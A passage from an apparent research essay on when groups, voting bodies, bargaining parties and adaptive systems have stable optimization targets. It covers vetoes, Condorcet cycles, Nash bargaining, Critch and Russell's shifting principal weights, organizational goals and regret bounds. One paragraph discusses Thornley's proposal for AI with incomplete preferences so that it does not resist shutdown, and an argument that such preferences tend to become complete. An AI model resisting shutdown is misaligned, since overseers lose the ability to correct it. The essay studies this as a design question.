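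Gustafsson disagrees, because the original egg is no longer available by the second swap and he regards having turned it down as a sunk cost that shouldn't affect the choice. But Thornley is asking whether capable agents will in fact have complete preferences, and an agent has a good reason to adopt a rule that prevents losses and never conflicts with what it wants. The rule does make the agent's choices depend on its past: an agent that gave up the egg for the album will refuse the egg minus a dollar, while one that always had the album may accept it.

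Wentworth later came to think that the committee wastes opportunities. In a simplified version of the example he wrote with Lorell, the friends are equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy, then receive one offer, equally likely to be mushroom, pepperoni or anchovy. If each friend can veto the offer, they end with mushroom 1/3 of the time, pepperoni 1/6 and anchovy 1/2.

John and David could sign a contract before they know which pizza they start with. John would promise not to veto a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David would promise not to veto one from anchovy to pepperoni. They would then end up with mushroom 1/6 of the time, pepperoni 1/3 and anchovy still 1/2. The contract moves 1/6 of the probability from mushroom to pepperoni, which both prefer, so each friend's expected utility rises by 1/6.

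If the friends instead started with anchovy twice as often as with mushroom, David would give up too much. They could fix this by tossing a coin when they sign and holding David to his promise only if it lands heads. Wentworth and Lorell argue that this works in general when a group prefers B to A but has no preference between C and either of them. The members can randomly fill in the missing preferences so that C is as likely as before and some of A's probability moves to B. If no three options are related this way, a utility function already describes the group. They conclude that a group with veto rights has an incentive to turn itself into a single utility maximizer.

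Under David and John's contract, the pair ranks pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom. If sausage is unavailable and offers keep coming, the friends end with pepperoni from every starting point, so the contract gives them one target. But they would then have no reason to sign it, because they never end with mushroom even without a contract, which leaves no probability to shift from mushroom to pepperoni. The argument therefore works only if the veto causes some waste. Wentworth and Lorell also acknowledge that the friends look ahead when signing the contract but not when trading, and that the argument may fail if the friends disagree about which offers are likely.

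In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley objected that the argument covers only one way to act on incomplete preferences, a veto that ignores future options. Suppose the friends have mushroom and can swap it for anchovy, then anchovy for pepperoni. John's veto stops the first swap and leaves them with mushroom, which both like less than pepperoni. A single agent with the same gaps in its preferences could look ahead and make both swaps without filling those gaps.

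But if David and John are separate people, looking ahead may not be enough. Once the anchovy pizza arrives, David has what he wants and can veto the next swap, so John needs a contract or some other reason to trust him. The case for completing preferences is stronger for a group of parties with vetoes than for one agent with several values. This matters for AI design because Thornley has proposed building systems with incomplete preferences so that they don't resist being shut down. Wentworth and Lorell consider their argument bad news for such plans.

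### Majority voting

Majority voting removes the veto, but it can create cycles. Suppose one client prefers the shed, then the lodge, then the cottage. Another prefers the lodge, then the cottage, then the shed, and the third prefers the cottage, then the shed, then the lodge. The shed beats the lodge by two votes to one, the lodge beats the cottage by the same margin, and so does the cottage against the shed. This is called a *Condorcet cycle*. The majority's preferences are inconsistent even though each client's ranking is consistent, so a builder who charged for each change of plan could use the group as a money pump.

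A group whose votes cycle can still have a target. If all three clients prefer these three houses to 97 other designs, repeated votes will lead the crew from any of the 97 to one of the three, and then around the cycle. Three designs out of 100 is a small set (5.1 bits), and the crew will return to it after a disturbance.

The political scientist Richard McKelvey showed in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (1976) that cycles are usually not confined in this way. He proved that a series of majority votes can lead from any option to any other when the options vary along at least two dimensions, each voter prefers options closer to her own ideal, and every option loses to some other.

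To see how, suppose three clients vote on where in a large field to build, and each wants the house as close as possible to her favourite spot. Ann's spot is at (0, 0), Beth's at (40, 0) and Cara's at (0, 30), measured in metres, and the current site is (10, 10). Draw a line through two of the favourite spots and reflect the current site across it. The reflection is exactly as far from both spots as the current site is. A site just short of the reflection is closer to both, so it wins by two votes to one. Whoever sets the agenda can repeat this with different pairs:

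| Vote | Winning site, just short of | In favour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (22, 26) | Beth and Cara |
| 2 | (22, −26) | Ann and Beth |
| 3 | (−22, −26) | Ann and Cara |
| 4 | (47.6, 66.8) | Beth and Cara |

After four votes, the house is about 82 metres from Ann's spot, 67 from Beth's and 60 from Cara's, up from 14, 32 and 22 at the start. All three clients are worse off, even though a majority approved every move. McKelvey extended the theorem to a much wider class of preferences in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979) and noted that agendas can reach even Pareto-dominated outcomes.

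The exception is when some option is unbeaten. In *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989) explain that, with an odd number of voters, an option is unbeaten only if every *median line* passes through it. A median line has no more than half of the voters' ideal points on either side. If four clients favoured the corners of a square and a fifth favoured its centre, the centre would be unbeaten. The site closer to the centre would win any vote between two sites, so majority rule would rank sites consistently, with the centre as its target. But if the fifth client's favourite spot moved by a metre in any direction, no site would be unbeaten and the theorem would apply.

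Feld and colleagues nevertheless think that real votes are likely to end near the middle. They use the *yolk*, the smallest circle that touches every median line, to measure how far the voters are from having an unbeaten option. A single vote can move the outcome away from the yolk's centre by at most twice the yolk's radius. In the field, the yolk is the largest circle that fits inside the triangle formed by the three spots. Its radius is 10 metres, so a few votes can move the house a long way. With a smaller yolk, reaching a distant site would take a long series of votes that moves the house back and forth across the field.

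The person who sets the agenda also has to know everyone's preferences, and the voters have to support each slight improvement without looking ahead. If a rule required the original site to be in the last vote, the site 82 metres from Ann's spot would lose, since all three clients would vote against it. These limits make a central region a plausible rough target for majority voting, but they come partly from the voting procedure rather than from what the voters want.

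### Separate adjustments

Sometimes the parts don't make a joint decision at all. Suppose one player controls x and wants the product xy to be as small as possible, while another controls y and wants it to be as large as possible. Each continuously adjusts her own number in the direction that helps her, at a speed equal to the slope she faces:

dx/dt = −y and dy/dt = x

From x = 1 and y = 0, the second player raises y. Once y is positive, the first player gains by lowering x, and once x is negative, the second gains by lowering y again. Their position circles the origin at a constant distance, because x² + y² changes at the rate 2x(−y) + 2y(x) = 0. If someone pushes the players farther out, they continue on a larger circle. Only the players have goals, and the pair doesn't tend toward any small set of states.

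If the players move in steps, they drift outward. With a step size of 0.1, their distance from the origin grows by about 64% in 100 steps.

David Balduzzi and colleagues (2018), in *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games*, separated this circling from movement toward a common minimum. List the slope of each player's loss with respect to her own variable. The loss is what she wants to minimize, so it is xy for the first player and −xy for the second, and the slopes are y and −x. Then record how each slope changes with each variable in a matrix J, and split the matrix into two parts:

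J = S + A, where S = (J + Jᵀ)/2 and A = (J − Jᵀ)/2

Here Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns exchanged. For the game above, J has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), so S is zero and the motion is all rotation. If S is zero everywhere, Balduzzi and colleagues call the game a Hamiltonian game, after Hamilton's equations in classical mechanics.

If A is zero everywhere, the game is a *potential game*, and the players jointly descend a single function. For example, if one player adjusts x to minimize x² + xy and the other adjusts y to minimize y² + xy, their adjustments also lower x² + xy + y² until x and y reach zero. Neither player has that function as her objective, but the pair minimizes it, and the origin is the pair's target.

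Many games combine both kinds of motion. Suppose each player in the xy game also gets a small penalty for being far from zero, x²/20 for the first and y²/20 for the second. They still circle, but their distance from the origin falls by nearly half each time around, so the pair now has a target. The whole can therefore have a target even when its parts conflict, if there is also some pull toward a common point. Balduzzi and colleagues also used A to design a correction that bends each player's steps inward. With that correction, the original xy players reach the origin too, although their goals haven't changed.

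### When does a coalition have a target?

Some theorists model agents in general as coalitions of smaller agents. By itself this assumes very little. *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory* (Hara, Ok and Riella, 2015) shows that any preferences over lotteries have a coalitional representation if they satisfy independence and make every lottery at least as good as itself. Roughly, there is a list of coalitions, and lottery p is at least as good as lottery q if every member of some coalition finds it so. Unanimous consent corresponds to a single coalition of everyone, and majority rule among three clients to three coalitions of two. Preferences represented this way can leave some lotteries unranked and can contain cycles, so showing that a system behaves like a coalition doesn't show that it has a target.

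In *Geometric Rationality is Not VNM Rational*, Scott Garrabrant (2022) rejects the independence axiom and recommends that an agent with several parts maximize a weighted product of their expected utilities instead of a sum. Suppose one client cares only about the cheapness of the shed, lodge and cottage, and the other only about their warmth. With equal weights, the cottage's product is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. A fair coin toss between shed and lodge gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and any biased toss gives less. Maximizing the product therefore means choosing the fair toss, whereas the weighted sum is the same for the toss as for building the shed.

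But if the coin selects the shed and the group then recalculates, the shed's product is 1 × 0 = 0, while another toss would again be worth 0.25. A group that always recalculated would keep tossing and never build. This coalition can have a finished house as its target only if its members treat the first toss as binding.

A group can settle down only if it eventually stops returning to states it has left. One way to guarantee this is for some quantity to improve with every move. For the friends with vetoes, the sum of their utilities rises with every swap. For voters with an unbeaten site, the distance to that site falls, and in a potential game the players' common function improves. The group's target is then the set of states where the improvement stops, which may be a single house or, for a large committee, most of the available designs. A group that keeps moving in a cycle has no such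 quantity, but the cycle can be its target if it is small and the group returns to it from outside, as with the three houses among 100 designs. When the cycle covers the whole field, or every push puts the players on a new circle, the parts have targets but the group does not.

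## What happens to the target when priorities are renegotiated?

Two clients may agree on how much weight each one's wishes should carry, but the weights can still change during the work. The clients may have adopted a rule at the start that shifts the weights as events unfold, or one of them may get a better offer elsewhere and demand new terms. Both are *renegotiation*, a change in the weight given to different parties' objectives, made by the parties themselves or by a rule they agreed on. A theorem describes which rule parties should want when they hold different beliefs.

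### Betting on a cake

Harsanyi's case for a fixed weighted sum depends on the parties agreeing about probabilities, an assumption that Critch and Russell dropped. In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will soon divide a cake, giving either the whole cake to one of them or half to each. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

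An even split would give each of them 20. If they instead program the robot to give the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green, Alice expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27, and so does Bob. Both prefer this plan, which is in effect a bet with the cake as the stake, to the even split.

A robot that gives their utilities fixed weights after seeing the cake can't carry out this policy. If Alice's weight is r and Bob's is 1 − r, giving Alice the whole cake scores 30r, giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − r), and splitting it scores 20. Alice gets the whole cake only if r is at least 2/3, and Bob gets it only if r is at most 1/3, so no value of r allows both. Breaking ties according to colour doesn't help. At r = 2/3, for example, the robot is indifferent between splitting the cake and giving it all to Alice, so Bob never gets more than half and his expected utility is at most 20.

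This is consistent with the Polytope Lemma, by which every Pareto-optimal policy maximizes some weighted sum of expected utilities, because the lemma concerns expectations that the parties form before anyone has seen the cake. At that stage, equal weights favour the bet, which scores 27 against 20 for the split. The weights have to change only after the robot has seen the colour.

### How the weights change

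Critch and Russell call each party that the agent acts for a *principal*. They proved that under a Pareto-optimal policy, the weight of each principal at any time is

initial weight × probability that the principal's beliefs gave to the observations so far

This probability takes the agent's past actions as given, so a principal gains no weight for predicting them. At each step, the agent chooses the action with the highest weighted sum of expected utilities, calculating each principal's expected utility from that principal's beliefs.

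Suppose Alice and Bob start with weights of 0.5 each. If the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Only the ratio matters, so we can rescale the weights to 0.9 and 0.1. The three actions then have these scores:

| Cake | Alice's weight | Bob's weight | All to Alice | Half each | All to Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.9 | 0.1 | 27 | 20 | 3 |
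| Green | 0.1 | 0.9 | 3 | 20 | 27 |

The initial weights don't have to be equal. The robot will settle the bet the same way if Alice's initial weight is between about 0.18 and 0.82. The strength of the disagreement matters more. If Alice and Bob were each only 60% sure of the colour, the bet would be worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 to each of them, and they would rather split the cake. Under the rule, the robot also splits the cake evenly, because that is the best action with weights of 0.6 and 0.4.

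The proof turns the disagreement into uncertainty about a single imaginary world, where a coin toss at the start decides whether things work as Alice believes and only her utility counts, or as Bob believes and only his counts. By the Polytope Lemma, a Pareto-optimal policy maximizes expected utility in this world for some bias of the coin. A red cake is evidence that the coin came down on Alice's side, and updating on it by Bayes' rule raises the probability of that from 0.5 to 0.9. These probabilities are the weights.

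The coin mixes a question of fact with a question of whose wishes ought to count, and nobody has to believe in it. But Critch (2017) suggests in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* that a person whose values shifted according to this rule might feel that she was finding the answer to a moral question.

If the principals share the same beliefs, every observation multiplies their weights by the same factor, so their relative weights stay fixed, as Harsanyi's do. If their beliefs differ even slightly, their relative weights can change greatly over many observations. Suppose Alice thinks that each day has a 60% chance of rain and Bob thinks 40%. Each wet day multiplies the ratio of her weight to his by 1.5, and each dry day divides it by 1.5. If 60 of the next 100 days are wet, the ratio grows by a factor of 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300. The agent will then do almost anything Alice wants, even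 in matters that have nothing to do with the weather. A principal who assigned zero probability to something that happens permanently loses all influence.

Alice and Bob accept these risks because each expects to win, but they can't both be right about the cake. Each expects 27 from the bet, but the bet yields a total of 30 whatever the colour, while the even split yields 40. A friend who thought the two colours equally likely would expect the bet to give them 15 each and would advise them to split the cake. The bet is Pareto-optimal only when we judge each person's prospects by that person's own beliefs. That explains why they would agree to it, but it gives an outsider much less reason to think it is good for them.

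The theorem has other demanding assumptions. Alice and Bob must have common knowledge of their beliefs (each knows what the other believes, knows that the other knows this, and so on) and still disagree. If Alice suspects that Bob has seen the cake at the bakery, she should treat his confidence as evidence. As Critch points out, she might even give up some of her weight in exchange for what he knows. The agent also needs a full memory, because its actions may depend on everything it has observed. Finally, the principals must choose the policy at the start and not change it afterward. Critch and Russell acknowledge that principals usually stay around after the agent starts work, and they leave the case where principals keep some control to future research.

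### Bargaining over the first weights

The theorem doesn't determine the initial weights. A robot that always gives Alice the cake satisfies it with an initial weight of 1 for her, but Bob would be unlikely to agree to help pay for such a robot. The weights the parties will accept depend on their *outside options*, meaning what each would get without an agreement.

In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed what is now called the *Nash bargaining solution*. The parties choose the agreement that maximizes the product of their gains:

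(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

Here u₁ and u₂ are the parties' utilities from the agreement, d₁ and d₂ are the utilities of their outside options, and neither party may get less utility than its outside option gives. Nash showed that only this solution meets four conditions. It is Pareto-optimal, it gives parties in identical positions equal utility, it doesn't depend on the scale of anyone's utility, and it stays the same if the parties lose options they wouldn't have chosen. Rescaling one party's utilities multiplies every product by the same factor, so it doesn't change which agreement is chosen, whereas it can with a weighted sum.

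Suppose Alice and Bob have ten units to divide, and each unit is worth 1 to whoever gets it. If both outside options are worth 0, the product of their gains is x(10 − x), where x is Alice's share. It is greatest when they take 5 each. If Alice receives an offer worth 4 from someone else, the product becomes (x − 4)(10 − x), which is greatest when she takes 7 and leaves Bob 3. Each of them is 3 better off than without an agreement. More generally, Alice gets 5 plus half of what remains when the value of Bob's outside option is subtracted from hers, as long as the two options total less than ten.

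The ten units and what each party wants haven't changed, but the target has moved from an even split to 7 and 3 because it depends on bargaining power. If the offer lapses and they bargain again, the target moves back.

The same thing can happen with the cake. When neither party has an outside option, the Nash solution is the original bet. But if Alice could get 25 elsewhere, the solution gives her the whole cake when it is red and half when it is green. She then expects 29 and Bob expects 18. The robot would divide the cake this way if Alice's initial weight were between about 0.82 and 0.95, so in Critch and Russell's terms, her outside option has raised her initial weight.

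This gives the parties a reason to exaggerate. If Alice has no other offer but persuades Bob that she has one worth 4, she gets two more of the ten units. Critch raises this problem and thinks a satisfactory method for learning what the parties want would have to prevent exaggeration or otherwise handle it.

### Can the loser reopen the deal?

Suppose the cake turns out to be red. Bob will now get nothing, and he and Alice no longer disagree about the colour, so he would like to renegotiate.

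If any change needs the consent of both parties, as in a committee whose members each have a veto, Alice would refuse a simple demand for half the cake, but Bob might be able to buy it from her. Half the cake is worth 20 to Bob, and Alice would lose 10 by giving it up. If a dollar is worth the same to both of them, any payment worth between 10 and 20 leaves both better off. The bet still stands, since Alice has only exchanged part of her winnings for money.

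Bob is in a stronger position if he can stop the robot by himself, so that nobody gets any cake until the two reach a new agreement. Both outside options are then 0, and the Nash solution is an even split. If the cake were green, Alice could stop the robot in the same way. The robot would then split the cake evenly whatever its colour, and if both parties foresaw this, each would expect 20 instead of the 27 they would expect if neither could reopen the deal.

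They could commit themselves by building a robot that takes no further instructions, or takes them only from both owners together. Alternatively, each could leave a deposit that goes to the other if the depositor stops the robot. Reopening the deal would raise Bob's utility from 0 to 20, so losing the deposit would have to lower it by more than 20. Without some such arrangement, the parties would like to adopt the theorem's policy but can't rely on it. Critch and Russell similarly point out that contracts between people with different beliefs work only if the parties are still willing to honour them once they know who won.

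### Organizations as standing bargains

Firms, universities and governments can't write contracts for every future event, so their members keep bargaining. The organization theorists Richard Cyert and James March made this central to their 1963 book *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm*. They wrote that "People (i.e., individuals) have goals; collectivities of people do not" (quoted in Gibbons, 2019, *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics*). In their view, a firm is a coalition of people who want different things, and its goals are the terms on which they currently cooperate.

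Members of a coalition win one another's support with *side payments*, which include money, authority, personal treatment and policy commitments. Because so many of these are policy commitments, Cyert and March regarded side payments as the main way an organization acquires particular goals. Gibbons gives the example of a business-school dean who wins over a majority of the faculty by promising to favour strategy and organizations over finance and accounting. The promise rewards the dean's supporters and sets the school's direction. This bargaining differs from dividing ten units because the promise affects how much there will be to share as well as who gets it.

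Managers therefore can't treat the organization as an instrument with a given purpose. Cyert and March had the impression that most managers spend much more time and energy managing their coalition than dealing with the outside world.

A decision in an organization usually has to meet many requirements at once. In his 1964 essay *On the Concept of Organizational Goal*, Herbert Simon called it largely arbitrary to single out one of them as the goal, and preferred to use the word for the whole set. For example, a crew might have to finish a house by autumn, within the budget, and in line with the fire code. Its target is the set of houses that meet all three requirements, with no ranking among those houses. Renegotiation can change one requirement and leave the others in place. If the clients extend the deadline, every house in the target stays and some others are added. If they cut the budget,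 some houses drop out. We can therefore say how much of the target has survived, which is harder when the parties change the weights in a sum.

Simon's account works best when some available option meets all the requirements. Cyert and March thought that the demands on a firm generally conflict too much for it to have a stable and consistent set of objectives. They called firms' response *quasi-resolution of conflict*, which includes attending to different goals at different times. Jonaityte and Warglien's *Attention and organizations* repeats Cyert and March's example of a firm under pressure both to keep production smooth and to satisfy its customers. The firm can deal with production first and customers afterwards.

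Suppose a factory makes 100 units a week while customers order 110. The backlog grows by 10 units a week, and the managers ignore it until it reaches 50. They then order overtime, which raises output to 135 a week and clears the backlog in two weeks. Production returns to 100, and the seven-week cycle starts again. If a breakdown adds 60 units to the backlog, the managers order more overtime than usual, and the factory goes back to the same cycle afterwards.

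This factory never reconciles its two goals, but it still has a target, which is the cycle itself. If only smooth production mattered, the backlog would grow without limit, and if only customers mattered, output would follow orders every week. The cycle depends on the managers continuing to switch at the same points. Jonaityte and Warglien describe a real case with a similar structure. In a 2008 study of insurance companies, Greve found evidence that firms that had met their profit goals turned their attention to size and grew as a result. Someone who watched such a firm only in good years might conclude that growth was its only goal.

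### A fixed rule or no lasting target

A system can keep a lasting target through renegotiation, because the parties may be following a fixed rule whose output varies with events. The cake robot is the clearest case, since its policy maximizes a single expected utility throughout, in the imaginary world with the coin. If someone takes the red cake from Alice after the robot has given it to her, a robot that can still act will bring it back. If someone tampers with the stored weights, a robot with a full memory can recalculate them from its record of what it saw. Before anyone sees the cake, we can already describe the robot's target as "whoever guessed the colour has the cake".

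Alice and Bob also follow a fixed rule if they recalculate the Nash solution every time one of them receives an offer. Their target moves more often than the robot's, but anyone who knows both outside options can predict it. But the rule lasts only as long as both accept it. Suppose Alice, with her offer worth 4, insists on 8 of the ten units instead of the 7 that the Nash solution gives her. Bob may well accept 2, since he would otherwise get nothing, and then nothing will bring the pair back to 7 and 3.

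Many organizations seem closer to this situation than to the robot's. Gibbons discusses recent economic models in which power inside an organization works more like a battle than a rule set by a formal design. We could still look for regularities in who wins, but a regularity counts as the organization's rule only if we can state it in advance and the organization returns to it when disturbed.

Even the standard of success may change. Cyert and March thought that organizations adapt partly by learning which measures of performance to attend to. A firm that switches from measuring profit to measuring size may consider itself successful both before and after the switch, even though it didn't pursue a single goal throughout.

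In the *garbage can model*, which Michael Cohen, March and Johan Olsen published in 1972, people, problems and opportunities to make decisions come and go independently of one another. Most decisions don't resolve the problems attached to them. They go through because the problems have moved to another decision, or because nobody has raised them yet. The goals a decision serves may then depend mainly on who happened to be paying attention.

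The dean's business school could work in either way. Suppose its statutes require a new vote on priorities every five years and bind everyone to the result in between. The school then has a fixed rule for setting its direction, and if a department departs from the agreed plan, the others can make it comply. But suppose the next dean can form a different majority at any time, and does so to turn the school toward finance. The old promise to strategy and organizations then no longer binds anyone, and the school has had two targets in succession.

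## Can a system optimize for a target that moves?

The business school that votes on its priorities every five years keeps the same rule while its direction changes. Flint's square-root program in *The ground of optimization* is a simpler case, whose behavior we can calculate exactly. The program's estimate returns to 1.414 if someone overwrites it, but goes to 1.732 if someone changes the constant 2 to a 3. If the target is fixed at the square root of two, changing the constant takes the system out of its basin. But we can also describe the program as having one target throughout, the square root of whatever the constant is.

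### The goal as part of the state

A *goal variable* is a part of a system's own state that determines which target the system moves toward. In the program it is the constant, which we can call c. The full state is then the pair (x, c), where x is the estimate. Each step changes x and leaves c alone:

x → x − 0.001 × 4x(x² − c)

c → c

If c and the guess are both positive and the guess is not too large, the pair moves to the curve x = √c. From (1, 2) it goes to (1.414, 2), and from (1, 3) to (1.732, 3). Overwriting c moves the pair off the curve, and the program brings it back to the curve at a different point. Flint's definition allows this, just as it allows a tree that loses a branch to grow into a different mature shape.

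The curve is also a small target. If we round x and c to two decimals, with x from 0 to 3 and c from 1 to 4, there are 301 × 301 = 90,601 pairs, and 301 of them lie on the curve, one for each value of c. Reaching the curve therefore counts as 8.2 bits of optimization, the same as reaching the one correct estimate out of 301 when c is fixed. If Flint's program also restored c to 2 whenever someone changed it, the target would be a single pair, and reaching it would count as 16.5 bits. The program lacks the other 8.2 bits because nothing in it favours one value of c over another.

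An outside change can therefore affect the state, the goal variable, or the rule that updates the goal variable. In Flint's program, that rule leaves c unchanged. If we add a line that moves c a tenth of the way back to 2 at every step, c recovers from being overwritten just as the estimate does, and anyone who wants the square root of three has to edit the new line. All three kinds of change can happen to trees. Cutting off a branch changes a tree's state, and editing the DNA in all its cells changes the shape it grows toward. A shift in climate changes which DNA later generations will carry.

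The weakness of defining the target as a relation between state and goal is that a system can also satisfy the relation by changing its goal, just as a building crew can make a house match its blueprint by redrawing the blueprint. In the program, suppose an added line moves c 4.8% of the way toward x² at each step. Near the square root of two, Flint's own line closes 1.6% of the gap between x and √c per step, so three-quarters of the closing now comes from changes in c. If someone raises the estimate by 0.1, it falls back by only about 0.025, and √c rises to meet it. The pair reaches the curve faster than before, but we should credit the system with less optimization, because changing c closed most of the gap.

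### How far behind

If the goal drifts, Flint's program has to keep running, so we delete the instruction that stops it when the slope is almost zero. Close to the root, the slope is about 8c times the error (the distance between x and √c). Each step subtracts 0.001 times the slope from x, which removes about 0.008c of the error, or about 1.6% when c is near 2.

If the root rises by the same amount at each step, the estimate falls behind. The lag grows by the drift and shrinks by the corrected share, and it settles where the two are equal:

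lag = drift per step ÷ share of the error corrected per step

If the root drifts by 0.0001 per step, the estimate lags behind it by 0.0001 ÷ 0.016 = 0.00625. If the constant rises by 0.0001 per step instead, the root rises by only about 0.000035, and the lag is about 0.002. The estimate never catches up, but if someone pushes it away, it returns to the same distance behind the root.

The share corrected depends on the goal. When c is 0.25, it is only 0.2%, so the same drift in the root leaves a lag of roughly 0.05. When c is near zero, there is almost no correction.

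Whether a lag is small depends on how far the goal travels. Suppose the root swings back and forth between 1.314 and 1.514. If a full swing takes 10,000 steps, the estimate stays within about 0.004 of the root. If it takes 100 steps, the estimate moves only about 0.025 to either side of 1.414, and its distance from the root reaches almost 0.1, about the same as if the estimate stood still. The system then no longer tracks the goal. It still has a small target, but that target is a narrow band around the average of the goal's positions.

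If a goal keeps moving in one direction, there may be no small target. If clients keep asking for three more rooms a month and the crew can build only two, the crew falls another room behind every month. The formula for the lag doesn't apply, because it assumes that the correction grows in proportion to the error, and the crew is already working at full speed. The site doesn't approach any particular house or stay within any fixed distance of the brief.

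### Attractors for laws that change

An ordinary attractor is where a system ends up if it runs forever. This definition doesn't work when the goal rises forever, because the system has no final position. Mathematicians who study laws that change with time often use a *pullback attractor* instead. They fix the observation date and move the starting date further and further into the past. If the system has been running long enough, its state on the observation date hardly depends on where it started. The states that remain possible are the attractor's position on that date, and repeating this for every date gives a target that moves.

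*Intraseasonal atmospheric variability under climate trends* (2025) states two conditions for a family of sets A(t), one for each date t. The system's own law must carry A(s) into A(t) for any earlier date s. And from any bounded set of starting states, the distance between the system at date t and A(t) must shrink to zero as the starting date goes back to minus infinity. One of the article's examples is

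dx/dt = −αx + σt

where α and σ are positive. The pull on x vanishes at x = σt/α, so that is the goal, and it rises at speed σ/α. Every solution eventually grows without limit, so there is no ordinary attractor, but there is a pullback attractor:

A(t) = (σ/α)(t − 1/α)

(The article prints this with a stray minus sign in front.) It is a straight line that trails the goal by σ/α², the goal's speed divided by the correction rate α. The lag formula therefore also holds in continuous time.

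With a moving attractor, a system recovers from a disturbance if it rejoins the path it would have followed without one. In the program with the drifting root, the gap between a disturbed run and an undisturbed one shrinks by 1.6% per step, so less than 1% remains after 300 steps. *Numerical Dynamics of Integrodifference Equations* (2022), which treats laws that work in discrete steps as Flint's does, notes that attractors defined by looking forward need not be unique. When all runs converge on one another, any of them would qualify as the attractor, whereas starting from the remote past singles out one path.

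When a system's law is changing, working out where the system would go under today's law can give the wrong target. The 2025 climate article tests this on a simple model of the atmosphere that Edward Lorenz introduced in 1984. With the heating contrast between equator and pole fixed at 1.99, the model had two attractors, a steady state that drew about 98% of the starting points and a repeating cycle. When the contrast instead declined over 150 years, with seasonal variation, and passed through 1.99 in July, the steady state had disappeared and every run followed the cycle. The researchers urge caution about applying this result to the real climate, but the model is enough to establish the mathematical point.

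Pullback attractors describe the effect of a system's long past, which *Tracking nonautonomous attractors in singularly perturbed systems of ODEs* (2024) notes is in general unrelated to what happens from now on. The survey *Attractors. Then and now* (2022) calls the lack of forward attraction a key drawback of the theory. Under the law dx/dt = 2tx, for example, x moves toward zero before date 0 and away from it afterward. A run that began long enough ago will be as close to zero as we like at any given date, so zero is the pullback attractor at every date, even after date 0, when the smallest disturbance grows. An optimizing system has to recover from future disturbances, so it needs forward attraction as well.

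The same mathematics covers some systems whose law of motion itself changes. *Asymptotic behaviour of dynamical systems with plastic self-organising vector fields* (2018) models a cognitive system in which this happens spontaneously, and proves that the system's observable behaviour has a pullback attractor under certain conditions. The main condition is that the state eventually enters a bounded region and stays there. A system can therefore settle onto a moving path even when the rules for its motion keep changing. But neither the theorem nor the general definition of a pullback attractor requires that path to be near anything one would call a goal. For example, the estimate that barely follows its fast-swinging root also has a pullback attractor.

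### Regret

Researchers in online optimization measure the distance from a moving goal directly, through what it costs. They study a learner that has to act before it knows the cost of its action. In each round t, the learner chooses xₜ, then finds out the cost function fₜ and pays fₜ(xₜ). Its *dynamic regret* over T rounds, as *On the Dynamic Regret of Following the Regularized Leader* (2025) defines it, is the total

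Σ [fₜ(xₜ) − fₜ(uₜ)]

where u₁ to u_T is a sequence of choices that we select for comparison. *Static regret* uses the same comparison choice in every round.

Suppose the loss is the squared distance from a goal that is 0 in the first half of the rounds and 1 in the second half. The best single choice is 0.5, which has a loss of 0.25 per round. A learner that always chooses 0.5 has no static regret, although it never follows the goal. Compared with the sequence that switches from 0 to 1 when the goal does, it has a dynamic regret of 0.25 per round. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) accordingly treats guarantees about dynamic regret as strictly stronger than guarantees about static regret.

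How well a learner can do depends on the *path length* P, the total distance the comparison sequence moves. Martin Zinkevich studied this in 2003 for convex costs, which are shaped like a bowl with no separate valleys. According to *Dynamic Regret of Strongly Adaptive Methods* (2017), he used the path length to bound the regret of a learner that steps down the slope of the latest cost, much as Flint's program does. Leaving out constants, the bound over T rounds is √T × (1 + P). *Adaptive Online Learning in Dynamic Environments* (2018) improved it to √(T × (1 + P)) with a new method, and *An Equivalence Between Static and Dynamic Regret Minimization* (2024) reports that this is the best possible in the worst case. If the goal moves a total of 99 units in 10,000 rounds, the older bound is 10,000, or 1 per round, and the newer one is 1,000, or 0.1 per round.

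The size of the learner's steps explains much of the difference. *Robust and learning-augmented algorithms for degradation-aware battery optimization* (2026) gives an explicit bound for stepping down the slope:

regret ≤ (5D²/2η) × P + ηTG²/2

Here η is the step size, D is the greatest distance between two choices (or 1, if that is larger), G is the steepest slope, and P includes an added 1 so that it is never zero. Longer steps reduce the first term because the learner catches up sooner, but they increase the second because each cost may be a poor guide to the next. The best step size is (D/G)√(5P/T), so the steps should be longer when the goal moves more. To set this step size, the learner would have to know P in advance. The 2018 method doesn't require this because its bound holds for every comparison sequence.

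If the goal moves by a fixed amount in every round, P and even the better bound grow in proportion to T. The bound then no longer guarantees that the average regret will fall to zero, just as a steady drift leaves the program with a permanent lag. An unpredictable goal is worse. If a coin toss puts the goal at 0 or 1 in each round and the loss is the distance from it, every choice from 0 to 1 has an average loss of 1/2, while a comparison sequence that is always right has no loss. *Adaptivity and Non-stationarity* (2021) notes that in the worst case no learner can make its dynamic regret grow more slowly than T unless we restrict how the goals or losses vary.

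Low regret alone doesn't show that a system is following its goal. A machine that plays back a recorded list of choices has no regret if the list happens to be right, but it would play back the same list if the goals changed. A pullback attractor shows that runs come together, but not whether they do so near the goal. To say that a system optimizes for a moving target, we need to show that disturbed runs rejoin a common path, and that this path stays close to the goal and changes when the goal does.

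### Does natural selection have a target?

Biologists often describe natural selection as an optimizing process, and its goal moves. In *The Organism as the Subject and Object of Evolution*, a chapter of their 1985 book, Levins and Lewontin explain that theories of historical change before Darwin were *transformational*. They held that a system changed because each of its elements changed during its own life. In Darwin's theory, a population can change without any such transformation, because some kinds of organism leave more offspring than others. The state that might approach a target is therefore the mix of types in the population.

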